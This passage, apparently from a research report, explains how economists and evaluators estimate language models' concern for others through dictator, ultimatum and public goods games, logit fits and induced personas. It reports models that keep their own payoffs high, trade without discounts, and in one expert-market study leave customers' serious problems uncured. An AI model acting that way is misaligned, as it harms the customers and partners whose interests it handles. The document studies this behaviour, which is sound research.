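In Rudolf Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test, the agent works through lists of choices between an equal division, such as £10 each, and an unequal one. The unequal division might give the other party £7 in one list and £13 in another. Within each list, the agent's own amount in the unequal division rises from one choice to the next, and the evaluator records when the agent starts to prefer that division.

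| Type | Switches when the other party gets £7 | Switches when the other party gets £13 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| Altruistic, λ = 0.5 | £11.50 | £8.50 |
| Inequity-averse, α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 | £14.50 | £10.50 |
| Spiteful, λ = −0.5 | £8.50 | £11.50 |

The altruist needs an extra £1.50 before it will take £3 from the other party, and will give up £1.50 to let them have £3 more. Both answers imply λ = 0.5. The inequity-averse agent needs an extra £4.50 to take the £3 when it is ahead, which implies λ = 1.5. When it would be behind, it needs an extra 50p to accept the other party getting £3 more, which implies a λ of about −0.17. The test can therefore detect concern that disappears or turns into envy once the other party is doing better.

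The lists also show whether the agent chooses consistently. If it takes the unequal division at £11, refuses it at £12 and takes it again at £13, it has no clear switching point, and the evaluator shouldn't calculate a λ from a single run through the list.

### Letting the other party refuse

In the ultimatum game, the responder's choices provide information about α, because rejecting an offer means giving up money to avoid being behind. With £10 to divide, an inequity-averse responder accepts an offer if it is at least

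10α/(1 + 2α)

The smallest offer an inequity-averse responder accepts is £1.43 for α = 0.2 and £3.33 for α = 1. Selfish and altruistic responders both accept any positive offer, so an agent that accepts £1 may be either.

A responder may reject an unequal offer because it dislikes the gap in payoffs or because it wants to punish the proposer. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's experiment with restricted offers separates these motives. Schmidt reports that about 45 percent of responders rejected the eight-two division when the proposer could have chosen an even split, and fewer did when the only alternative would have given the responder nothing. The difference measures how many people react to the proposer's intentions. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching module, adds two dictator games to a restricted ultimatum game to separate reactions to intentions from inequality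 aversion, and fear of rejection from altruism. An evaluator could also offer an AI agent the eight-two division through a random draw. If the agent accepts the division from the draw but rejects it from a proposer, the gap in payoffs can't be the reason for the rejection.

An evaluator can measure how much of a proposer's ultimatum offer comes from fear of rejection by having the same agent play the dictator game and subtracting the amount it gives there from its ultimatum offer. If the agent offers £4.50 in the ultimatum game and gives £2 in the dictator game, fear of rejection accounts for £2.50 of the offer.

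The remaining £2 may not measure all of the agent's concern. An agent with β = 0.3 gives nothing as a dictator, so the evaluator would attribute its whole ultimatum offer to fear of rejection, even though it would give if each pound were worth £3 to the recipient. The evaluator therefore still needs to vary the price of giving.

### How stakes and culture affect human offers

People usually offer 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, but such offers are less typical outside industrial societies. In experiments that Schmidt reviews, the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 percent, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 56 percent.

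Evidence on whether larger stakes change offers is mixed. In another Indonesian experiment, stakes of up to three months' income had no effect on proposers. But *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment in northeast India in which proposers offered a smaller share as the sum rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The average offer there was only 19 percent, but the instructions had told proposers that a low offer could earn them more, so this figure isn't a good general benchmark for human generosity.

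### Models that offer more than half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six language models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. Each side could be a human or an AI. When the model's own side was human, the model acted as that person's adviser. Araujo and Uhlig planned 50 repetitions of each combination. The table shows averages over all of them.

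| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Offers above half are hard to explain with either of the usual formulas. An inequity-averse proposer wouldn't choose to end up with less than the other player. An altruist would offer more than half only if its λ were above 1, and then it would offer everything.

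The models' written reasons mostly concerned the risk of rejection. In one answer, Mistral suggested that its user keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, to make acceptance more likely. This would earn the user more on average than offering $5 only if the responder accepted $5 less than a fifth as often as $9. When Mistral itself was the responder, the minimum it would accept averaged less than $5. Its advice therefore looks more like poor reasoning about the responder than generosity.

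Araujo and Uhlig conclude in a revised abstract that these "altruistic" offers reflect acceptance risk. That interpretation also fits the effect of stakes, since a proposer might expect people to reject large sums less often. For four of the six models, the share offered fell by 5 to 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the total. Neither a constant λ nor Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this, because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the best share unchanged. However, Gemma offered a larger share as the stakes rose, and GPT-5 mini's share hardly changed. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that the models' written reasons may not explain how they chose their offers.

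When both sides were human, GPT-5 mini suggested offering only about 3 or 4 percent. This advice looks selfish, but it could cost the user money because people often reject offers below 20 percent. The low offers might come from a selfish preference combined with a mistaken belief that the responder will accept anything.

### Comparing the same model in both games

Polachek and colleagues compared ten models' choices in ultimatum and dictator games, collecting 150 answers from each model under each of 20 conditions. They adapted the instructions from the Indian experiment and told the models to respond as if they were human. The average offers in the table exclude a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees, which the human experiment didn't use.

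| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than it gave as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| People in the Indian experiment | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
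| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, it most often offered one rupee but frequently offered more, and in its reasoning it considered how little it could offer without risking rejection. We would expect this from a selfish agent that is unsure how the responder will react.

The five models marked "no" gave more when the recipient had no power to reject. Concern for the recipient doesn't explain this, because a caring proposer has no reason to offer less to someone who can reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games. The instructions may have contributed. Both versions recommended the smallest possible offer, but only the ultimatum version explained at length why a responder should accept it.

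*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the amounts language models gave away differed less between the dictator and ultimatum games than people's do. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave more than human dictators, but only Qwen offered more than human proposers. Other early estimates of inequity aversion relied on the ultimatum game alone. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found a higher β and a lower α in language models than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated a β of 0.54 for Gemma, a Google model that accepted any positive offer. If a proposer's generosity partly reflects fear of rejection, these estimates of β are too high.

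### Equal splits in the dictator game

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Do LLMs Want?* by having ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) play the dictator game. Most divided the money nearly equally, but Gemma 3 gave nothing.

Cook and colleagues also used a "pie game", in which one player divides the money into two accounts and the other chooses which account to take. A selfish player should divide the money equally, since the other player will take the larger account. All eight models with reported results put close to half in each account. Gemma 3 therefore changed its division when the other player could choose, as a selfish agent would. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, divided the money about equally in both games. It might dislike unequal payoffs or just divide any sum in half.

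Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the dictator choices of nine models and estimated a β between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of them. They compared these estimates with coefficients of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for people and concluded that most of the models were more inequality-averse. But an agent with a β above 1 would throw away its own money to narrow its lead, and the dictator game doesn't test whether these models would do that.

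Data from the game also can't determine how large β is when choices are partly random. In the fitted formula, offers become less common as they move away from an equal split in either direction. The data show how quickly they do so on each side, but these two rates aren't enough to determine the three unknowns α, β and the amount of randomness. The estimates for Phi 4, a Microsoft model, are β = 1.48 and α = 1.82, but setting β to 0.71 and α to zero, with about a fifth as much randomness, predicts the same choices. Because Phi 4 usually splits the money equally, an evaluator can conclude that its β is above 0.5, if it has these preferences at all, but not that it dislikes inequality more than people do. Varying the price of giving would provide the information needed to determine all three unknowns.

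The broader literature doesn't settle how generous models are. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review, found that models are often fairer or more cooperative than people in strategic games, but that published abstracts rarely give the size of the difference. By contrast, Araujo and Uhlig summarise *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) as finding that models rarely minimise inequality when they allocate resources.

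### Does a generous split predict fair trading?

If an agent's preferences stay the same across settings, an allocation game can help distinguish between possible motives for its behaviour in a market. Suppose a seller charges £80 for the laptop when it could have charged £95. If it also refuses to pay £1 to give a stranger £10, it probably didn't choose the lower price out of altruism.

Some evidence suggests that preferences carry over from one setting to another. Horton and colleagues chose the mix of selfish, efficiency-minded and inequity-averse agents that best reproduced human choices in the one-player games. The same mix then predicted human choices in games with two decision-makers, with about half the squared error of the models without assigned preferences. However, these were all short games about dividing money. In the field experiments Schmidt reviews, paying workers less than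 promised reduced their output, so at least some of the fairness people show in the laboratory also affects real work.

Cook and colleagues restated the dictator game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer declines, the trader can still sell at the full price. The possible payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, but the models generally moved towards giving no discount. Llama 4 Scout, which often gave close to half in the original game, gave nothing.

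This result suggests that a model can share money in an allocation game and still trade selfishly, so an equal split doesn't show how it would set a price. The models may have learned that people share a pot of money but don't give discounts without getting something in return. They may also recognise the dictator game from economics papers, and their reasoning suggested that the trading version made them less likely to draw on that literature.

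Cook and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity. Using only the currency trade, they measured how a model's activity differed between a prompt that described it as fair and one that described it as rationally optimising. Adding this difference to the same model's activity in the ordinary dictator game, or subtracting it, changed how much the model gave. Something inside the model therefore influences both kinds of choice, but it may be a general response to words such as "fair" rather than a concern for the other party that the model already has when it trades.

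Another difficulty is that trading agents usually handle someone else's money. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 70B would offer another AI about 92 percent of $10 when playing for itself, but about 20 percent when advising a person. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Llama 4 Scout gave about 45 percent when it played the dictator and about 1 percent when it advised one. A model's generosity with its own imaginary money is therefore weak evidence of whether it would give away its user's.

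GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, but in Erlei and Meub's expert market it left nearly every serious problem uncured when it had no stated objective. The two results could be consistent, since fear of rejection can explain a high offer and customers in the expert market couldn't refuse treatment. But the prompts also differed, and Abels and colleagues found that standard preference tasks didn't reliably predict play in social dilemmas. Both are reasons not to treat generosity in one game as a general trait.

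An evaluator can make the comparison cleaner by matching the payoffs in the two tests. With no legal rules and a price of 8, an expert that leaves a serious problem uncured earns 6 while the customer loses 8. If the expert cures it, both earn 2. Adding 10 to every payoff gives an allocation choice between 16 for the agent and 2 for the other party, or 12 each. In both tests, helping costs the agent 4 and gains the other party 10, and each option leaves the same gap between the two parties' payoffs. If the agent chooses 12 each but leaves the customer's problem uncured, the payoffs can't explain the difference. To find out where the agent stops helping, the evaluator can then change the allocation choice one step at a time, first describing the money as the user's and then describing the choice as a sale.

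## Estimating the weight an agent gives to others

Changing a choice one step at a time works well if the agent stops helping at one clear point. A language model often has no such point, because its replies involve random sampling. It may help in 30 of 100 identical trials and refuse in the other 70. The evaluator then needs a rule that links these frequencies to λ, the weight the agent gives to the other's payoff.

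### From frequencies to a weight

The usual choice is the logit rule. If the agent values an option at U = own payoff + λ × other's payoff, its probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(U_A − U_B)))

The choice precision κ measures how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. At κ = 0 it picks either option with equal probability, and at a very high κ it almost always picks the one it values more. Between these extremes, the agent makes fewer errors as the difference in value between the options grows. The log-odds of choosing A over B, log(P(A)/P(B)), equal κ(U_A − U_B).

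Suppose an agent picks 6 for itself and 8 for the other over 10 for itself and nothing for the other in 30% of trials. The log-odds of 30% are −0.847, and the first option is worth 6 + 8λ − 10 more than the second, so

κ(8λ − 4) = −0.847

This equation has two unknowns, and it holds both for λ = 0.25 with κ = 0.42 and for λ = 0.45 with κ = 2.12. The first pair describes an agent with modest concern that chooses carelessly. The second describes an agent that cares almost twice as much and chooses carefully, but finds the two options almost equally good. More trials of the same choice would give a more precise estimate of the 30%, but would not show which pair is correct.

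We can tell the two agents apart by offering each a menu where it gives up 1 instead of 4 to provide the same 8. Helping is then clearly the better choice for both agents, so the careful one should almost always help, while the careless one should still refuse quite often.

| Menu | λ = 0.25, κ = 0.42 | λ = 0.45, κ = 2.12 |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) chosen over (10, 0) | 30% | 30% |
| (9, 8) chosen over (10, 0) | 60% | over 99% |
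| (3, 4) chosen over (5, 0) | 40% | 40% |

The two menus also determine κ and λ if neither prediction is right. If the agent chose (9, 8) in 80% of trials, then κ(8λ − 1) = 1.386. Subtracting the first equation gives 3κ = 2.233, so κ is 0.74 and λ is 0.36.

### Choosing menus that carry information

The menu in the last row of the table doesn't help distinguish the two agents. It halves every payoff in the first menu, which halves the log-odds for both agents, so they still behave alike. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) prove a general version of this for two-player zero-sum games. They show that choices determine both the payoffs and the precision only if the observations vary in enough independent ways, play isn't uniformly random, and the researcher fixes the overall scale of the payoffs in advance.

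The last condition sets the weight on the agent's own payoff to 1. Without it, we couldn't distinguish an agent that counts its own pound as 2 and the other's as 0.5, with κ = 0.21, from one that counts them as 1 and 0.25, with κ = 0.42, because both choose in exactly the same way. The condition also means that λ measures only relative concern, and that κ depends on the units, so it would be a hundred times smaller in pence than in pounds.

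Random choice can make estimation easier as well as harder. If an agent never errs, its choice of (10, 0) from the first menu shows only that its λ is below 0.5, and its choice of (9, 8) from the second shows only that λ is above 0.125. The evaluator then needs many more menus to narrow the range. If the agent sometimes errs, its error rate also shows how close it is to indifference. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for games in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds, showing that the follower's preferences are easier to learn if it responds with some noise.

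This advantage disappears when an agent almost always makes the same choice. In Erlei and Meub's expert market with no rules, GPT-5.1 with no stated objective cured about 0.2% of serious problems. Curing cost it 4 and gained the customer 10, so the cure rate fits both λ = 0 with κ = 1.6 and λ = 0.35 with κ = 12. Both λ values are below 0.4, the limit that follows from the choices alone, so the logit rule adds nothing until the evaluator lowers the cost of curing.

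In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and a contribution usually has the same return for everyone. Raising that return lowers the giver's net cost and increases the benefit to others, so a rise in contributions could reflect either effect. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) separated the two effects by giving each contribution an internal return for the giver and an external return for someone else. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of contributing respond to the internal return in proportion to κ and to the external return in proportion to κλ, so dividing the second response by the first gives λ. Their working paper, *Altruism and Noisy Behavior in One-Shot Public Goods Experiments*, reports ten versions played without feedback. People generally contributed more as the external return rose, which confusion alone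 would not explain.

### When the other party can respond

In a menu, the agent's choice fixes both payoffs. In a game, its choice also depends on what it expects the other player to do. Suppose helping still costs the agent 4 and gives the other player 8, but there is a second round in which the other player may return the favour on the same terms. At κ = 0.42, three very different agents would help in 30% of trials:

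- an agent with λ = 0.25 that expects nothing in return;
- a selfish agent that thinks helping creates a one in four chance of getting 8 back;
- a selfish agent that thinks the chance is one in two, but counts the next round's points at half their value.

All three agents value helping at 2 points less than refusing, so the evaluator can't tell an agent's concern for others from its expectations or impatience unless the design controls what the agent expects.

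An evaluator can even mistake short-sightedness for spite. Suppose helping brings an even chance of repayment, but the agent with λ = 0.25 considers only the current round and helps in 30% of trials. An evaluator who knows κ and assumes that the agent plans ahead would calculate the value of helping as (−4 + 4) + 6λ. The +4 is the agent's expected repayment, and the 6 is the other player's gain after subtracting an average repayment of 2. From the 30% rate, the evaluator would infer that λ = −0.33, which would mean that the agent wants the other player to lose.

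An agent that happens to help in the first round and then repeats itself out of habit will also look consistently generous. Similarly, some of the pricing agents kept prices high because they rarely changed them.

Adding more noise to the model doesn't solve these problems, because the errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example of someone who eats at a doughnut shop on two walks and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model with only random errors infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model also allows for temptation, which makes the shop harder to resist when it is close, and assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café.

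### Working backwards from play

Game theory normally predicts behaviour from the players' payoffs. The inverse game problem is to find payoffs that would explain observed behaviour. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that, without restrictions, this problem has useless solutions. If every outcome is worth zero to everyone, no player can gain by changing strategy, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. Researchers avoid this by assuming a formula with a few unknown numbers. Here the material payoffs are known, and the unknowns are λ and the parameters that describe how the agent makes decisions.

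The estimate depends on how the evaluator assumes the agent makes decisions. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) tested this on experiments in which people repeatedly played games with two options each. Noti hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from the players' choices and compared the estimate with the true value. Four methods that allowed for human errors, including one based on the logit rule, were more accurate than the classic method, which assumes that play is in equilibrium. A fifth method, which assumes only that players tend towards choices they will regret less, produced fewer near-exact estimates but had a smaller average squared error. An evaluator can run this check on an agent's concern for others only after giving the agent a known preference, because otherwise nobody knows the true value.

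No amount of data on an agent's choices can determine its preferences without an assumption about how it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable decision process. For example, an agent that likes money for both parties and picks the option it likes best behaves exactly like one that dislikes money for both parties and picks the option it likes least. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude the second account, because it is about as simple as the first. The logit rule excludes it by requiring κ to be at least zero. Most people would accept that assumption, but the observed choices don't establish it.

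When several explanations fit the data, the evaluator can report all of them. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) presents a method for recovering every payoff function consistent with observed play. In the menu example, an evaluator who had seen only the first menu but had good reason to think that κ was between 0.42 and 2.12 could report that λ was between 0.25 and 0.45.

### A model of preferences and mistakes

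In October 2026, Abels and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They assumed that an agent scores an outcome by

U = (1/10) × { m × [(1 − a) × own + a × other] − g × |own − other| + v × environment }

The weights m, g and v measure how much the agent cares about money, the gap between the players and an environmental outcome. A positive g means the agent dislikes gaps, and a negative g means it likes them. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale. The altruism share a is the fraction of the money weight that goes to the other player's money, with the rest going to the agent's own. If g is zero, a corresponds to λ = a/(1 − a), so a = 0.2 gives λ = 0.25, and a = 0.5 gives λ = 1, which is equal concern for both players.

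Five more numbers describe how the agent turns these scores into choices.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision, κ | How closely choices follow the scores |
| Discount factor, δ | How much later rounds count |
| One-step weight, ω | How often the agent considers only the current round |
| Repetition bias, b | How strongly it tends to repeat its last action, or to avoid it if negative |
| Lapse rate, ε | How often it picks at random, whatever the scores |

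Each decision has 11 possible actions, and the probability of any one of them is

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε/11

P_full is the logit probability for an agent that plans over all remaining rounds, and P_one is the logit probability for an agent that looks only at the current round. Both include the repetition bias.

Abels and colleagues fitted the model by comparing how probable different parameter values made the observed choices. In the menu example, suppose an agent picks (9, 8) six times out of ten. The pair λ = 0.25 and κ = 0.42 makes those ten choices more than four million times as probable as the pair λ = 0.45 and κ = 2.12 does. The lapse rate keeps one slip from affecting this comparison too much. Under the second pair, the probability that the agent refuses (9, 8) is 0.4% without lapses and about 5% with a lapse rate of 10%.

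The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before any data are observed, and updates it to a posterior using the agent's choices. The prior for *a* was uniform between 0 and 1. The other priors favoured agents that plan ahead and rarely err, so the estimates included short-sightedness or lapses only when the choices gave evidence of them.

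### Three dilemmas with a scripted partner

The language model played with one partner for one to five rounds. In each round, each player received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10, whose meaning depended on the game.

- In the public goods game, it was a contribution. Each token returned between 0.525 and 0.975 to the contributor and a separately chosen amount in the same range to the partner.
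- In the collective-risk dilemma, players contributed towards a threshold of 5, 10 or 15 tokens. If they missed it, there was a 10 to 90 percent chance that both would lose between a quarter and all of what they had kept.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, it was effort spent on a shared stock. More total effort lowered the return on each unit and could make the stock collapse.

The public goods game can offer the agent either of the two menus described earlier. With an internal return of 0.6 and an external return of 0.8, an agent that contributes all 10 tokens loses 4 and gives its partner 8. If the internal return rises to 0.9, the agent loses only 1.

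In the other games, a selfish agent often has reason to protect its partner. Suppose the threshold is 10, the partner always contributes 5, and missing the threshold brings a 90% chance of losing everything. A selfish agent contributes the missing 5 tokens because it would otherwise lose 9 on average. If missing the threshold instead brings a 50% chance of losing three-quarters, a selfish agent expects to lose only 3.75 and contributes nothing, while an agent with λ above two-thirds still contributes 5. If effort on the common resource is profitable until the total reaches 18, and the partner always spends 6, a selfish agent spends 6 in a single round and an agent with equal concern spends 3. Cooperation in these games is therefore evidence of concern for the partner only in some scenarios, which is a reason to use many of them.

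Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each game. They varied the number of rounds, the players' starting money, how much each player earned from the same result, and the environmental consequences. The environmental outcome never affected anyone's earnings, and in some public goods scenarios contributing made that outcome worse. The researchers ran 100 of the scenarios ten times each to measure how much the model's choices varied, and ran the other 400 once.

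The partner followed a fixed rule, which the prompt stated. It might always choose the same number, copy the agent's last choice, punish a selfish choice for one round, make up a missing contribution or protect the remaining stock. If the agent understands and believes the rule, its expectations about the partner are known. For instance, with the returns of 0.6 and 0.8, a selfish agent facing a partner that copies it should contribute in the first of two rounds, because it gives up 4 and gets 8 back, but not in the second.

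The agents were the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B (Google), Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) and Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba). Each also completed 15 allocation tests, ten adapted from earlier research and five new, with 220 menus in all. The tests included dictator choices, Kerschbamer's switching lists and decisions about giving tokens to an environmental cause. The same utility formula applied to the tests and the games, so the estimates were comparable.

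### Generous in the tests, selfish in the games

With no instruction about what to value, all three models put about equal weight on their own money and the other person's in the allocation tests (a λ of about 1). But in every game, the altruism share was close to zero. The environmental weight was also much higher in the tests than in the games, while the weight on payoff gaps was close to zero in both.

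A difference in parameters matters only if it changes behaviour, so Abels and colleagues used the model fitted to the allocation tests to predict choices in the last round of each game. That round leaves nothing to plan for, so limited foresight can't explain a bad prediction. The language models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept their own payoffs high and left the partner with little.

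The last round of the public goods game is the strongest evidence in the study. The partner can't react to the agent's choice, and the cost and benefit of a contributed token don't depend on what the partner contributes. The agent therefore has no strategic reason to give or to hold back, whether it is selfish or caring. Partners earned more in the other two games, but this is consistent with an altruism share near zero, because a selfish agent would also have averted many of the losses and avoided overcrowding the resource.

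### Agents told what to care about

These results would mean little if the games could not detect altruism, so Abels and colleagues checked whether they could. They created induced types by writing 24 personas in ordinary language. For example, one persona cares only about other people's material outcomes, and another cares equally about its own money and the environment. They then compared the estimated weights with the intended ones for 23 of the personas, excluding one that cared about nothing and had no target weights.

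The table gives the correlation between intended and estimated weights, pooled over all four preference parameters and all three models. It also gives the average estimated altruism share for personas told to put none of their money weight on the other party's money, and for those told to put all of it there.

| Setting | Correlation with intended weights | Altruism share when 0 was intended | Altruism share when 1 was intended |
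|---|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.05 (all games) | 0.93 (all games) |
| Public goods game | 0.89 | | |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 | | |
| Allocation tests | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Both the games and the tests can therefore distinguish strongly selfish agents from strongly altruistic ones, so neither the low altruism in the games nor the equal concern in the tests is likely to result from an insensitive method. This check matters for the tests' estimate of 0.5 because 0.5 is also the middle of the prior, which a method returns when the choices are uninformative.

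The high correlations are due in large part to extreme personas, and intermediate ones were harder to tell apart. In the games, personas with intended money weights of one-third and one-half had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The estimates also depended on the setting. A persona told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool one. Personas told to give the environment no weight still had an estimated weight of 0.21 in the allocation tests, compared with 0.03 in the games. Some of the uninstructed models' apparent environmental concern in the tests may therefore be an artifact of the tests.

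The correlation also varied by model. In the games, it was highest for Gemma at 0.92, compared with 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse. In the allocation tests, it was lowest for Gemma at 0.79, compared with 0.85 for Qwen and 0.84 for Muse.

### Predicting choices outside the fitted data

If an estimated weight describes something about the agent, it should help to predict choices that didn't go into the estimate. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to three-quarters of each game's scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every scenario.

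The full model, which fitted both preferences and behavioural parameters, predicted better than a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences. It also predicted better than a model that kept the intended preferences and fitted only the behavioural parameters. This second comparison is more informative because it means that the agents departed from their instructions in consistent ways, as well as making mistakes. The full model also outperformed one that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions.

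They then used all the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. In most cases, these predictions matched the agent's actual choice at least as often as the choices of a perfect planner with the intended preferences did. The exceptions were the predictions for Qwen in the common-pool game, and those for Muse in the public goods game when the parameters came from the common-pool game. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games, possibly because that game shares features with both.

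This is weaker support for stable preferences than it may seem. The perfect planner is easy to beat on some measures because it gives almost no probability to any action except the best one. More importantly, the comparison across games used the 23 personas. Each of those agents read the same instruction about its values at the start of every game, and that instruction alone could produce the consistency. For an agent without a persona, the main evidence is that the altruism share was near zero in all three games. This pattern is real, but a model that always favours its own score in anything resembling a game would also show it.

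### What the formula can't represent

An estimate can only describe preferences that the formula allows. Abels and colleagues' formula has no term for Kantian morality, the other player's intentions, or a fixed rule such as always contributing half. It also requires a to be at least zero, so it can't represent an agent that always wants its partner to have less, and the closest fit to such an agent will often be a selfish one. An altruism share near zero could therefore reflect either selfishness or mild spite.

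With two players and no environmental concern, the formula is another way of writing Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequality aversion. The laptop seller with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 makes the same choices as an agent with an altruism share of 0.2 and an equal dislike of gaps in either direction, worth 0.4 of a token for each token of difference. We could therefore call the seller altruistic under one formula but not the other, and none of its choices would show which description is right. An evaluator should report how much the agent gives up for the other when ahead and when behind, since these amounts are the same in both formulas.

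In Abels and colleagues' version, β must be at least as large as α because a can't be negative, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed the reverse for people. Abels and colleagues' version therefore can't describe an agent that hates being behind but hardly minds being ahead, though Fehr and Schmidt's can.

### Unstable preferences or the wrong model?

The difference between the tests and the games might mean that the models have no stable concern for others, or that they have a stable preference that the formula measures incorrectly. Suppose an agent maximises ln(own) + 0.4 × ln(other). Given 10 tokens to divide with someone who has none, it gives away 2.86. In the public goods game where each contributed token returns 0.6 to the agent and 0.8 to its partner, it contributes nothing if the partner already has 10 tokens, because it puts less value on extra tokens for someone who already has some.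 A formula that counts every token equally would need a λ of at least 1 to explain the gift and at most 0.5 to explain the refusal.

If this explanation were right, the fitted model should have shown some dislike of inequality, because the same agent would contribute if it started 30 tokens ahead. The scenarios included leads of that size, but the model showed almost no such dislike. An evaluator could check more directly by estimating λ separately for scenarios in which the partner starts rich and scenarios in which the partner starts poor.

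Alternatively, the agents may overlook part of the problem. A dictator menu shows both payoffs side by side, but in the games the agent has to work out the partner's earnings from a rule while also considering its own earnings and the environment. An agent that cares about its partner but usually calculates only its own result would look selfish. The behavioural parameters don't capture this, because they describe errors in following the whole score, not a tendency to drop part of it. Showing the agent the partner's earnings for every possible choice would test this explanation.

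The recipient also went from being passive in the tests to having its own tokens and making its own choices in the games. People, too, may feel less responsible for someone who can act. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing objectives without changing how the outcomes are presented. They acknowledge that fitting preferences and behaviour together isn't guaranteed to separate them uniquely. They also used only one description of each game.

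On the present evidence, a single λ does not describe these models correctly. The allocation tests and the public goods game offer similar trades between the players' payoffs, both detect altruism when instructions make an agent altruistic, and in the last round the agent has no later rounds to plan for. Either the weight depends on the situation or the agent applies it only in some situations.

### From dilemmas to markets

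None of the three games is a market. They have no prices, customers or rivals competing for a sale, so we can't infer from the near-zero altruism how these models would treat a buyer. The method can still be used in a market, provided that the agent's concern for others can affect its choices there.

In the expert market, an agent's choices at two sets of prices are enough to estimate both λ, the weight it gives to the customer's payoff, and κ, how strongly its choices respond to differences in utility. When customers can see which treatment they receive, the log-odds that the expert cures a serious problem are κ(10λ − 4) if both treatments have the same price, and κ(8λ − 2) if the major treatment costs the customer 2 more. Suppose an expert cures 20% of serious problems at equal prices and 50% when the major treatment costs more. At 50% the expert is indifferent, so 8λ − 2 = 0 and λ = 0.25.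 The 20% cure rate at equal prices then gives κ ≈ 0.92.

In a competitive market where selfish and altruistic agents act alike, the same calculation still produces an estimate, but the estimate reflects only the prior. The choices are equally probable under every λ, so the posterior is the same as the prior. With Abels and colleagues' uniform prior, the middle estimate would be an altruism share of 0.5, which is equal concern for the other party. An evaluator who looked only at that number could call an agent altruistic without any evidence. The evaluator can detect the problem by checking whether the interval is as wide as it was before any data came in.

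Unlike an agent playing with scripted partners, a seller in a real market also has to guess how its rivals will react, and the evaluator can mistake a wrong guess for a preference. In a simulated market, the evaluator can script the rivals, disclose their rules and ask the agent to predict their next move before it chooses. If the predictions are wrong, the evaluator can use them in place of the true rules when estimating λ. The agent may also give different weights to its user, its customer and its rival, so the evaluator has to vary each party's gains separately.

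## Ruling out prompts, reputation and recall

Suppose an expert keeps curing serious problems at a cost to itself, and the evaluator estimates its λ at 0.5. The expert may still give the customer's payoff no weight. It may be following a prompt to be fair, protecting its reputation, or repeating what people did in a published experiment. The evaluator can test each explanation by changing something that would affect the expert's behaviour only if that explanation is right.

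### Instructions that supply the answer

If a prompt tells an agent to maximise profit and the agent cheats its customers, it has followed its instructions. An agent with a λ of 0.5 might have done the same, so the experiment mainly tests obedience.

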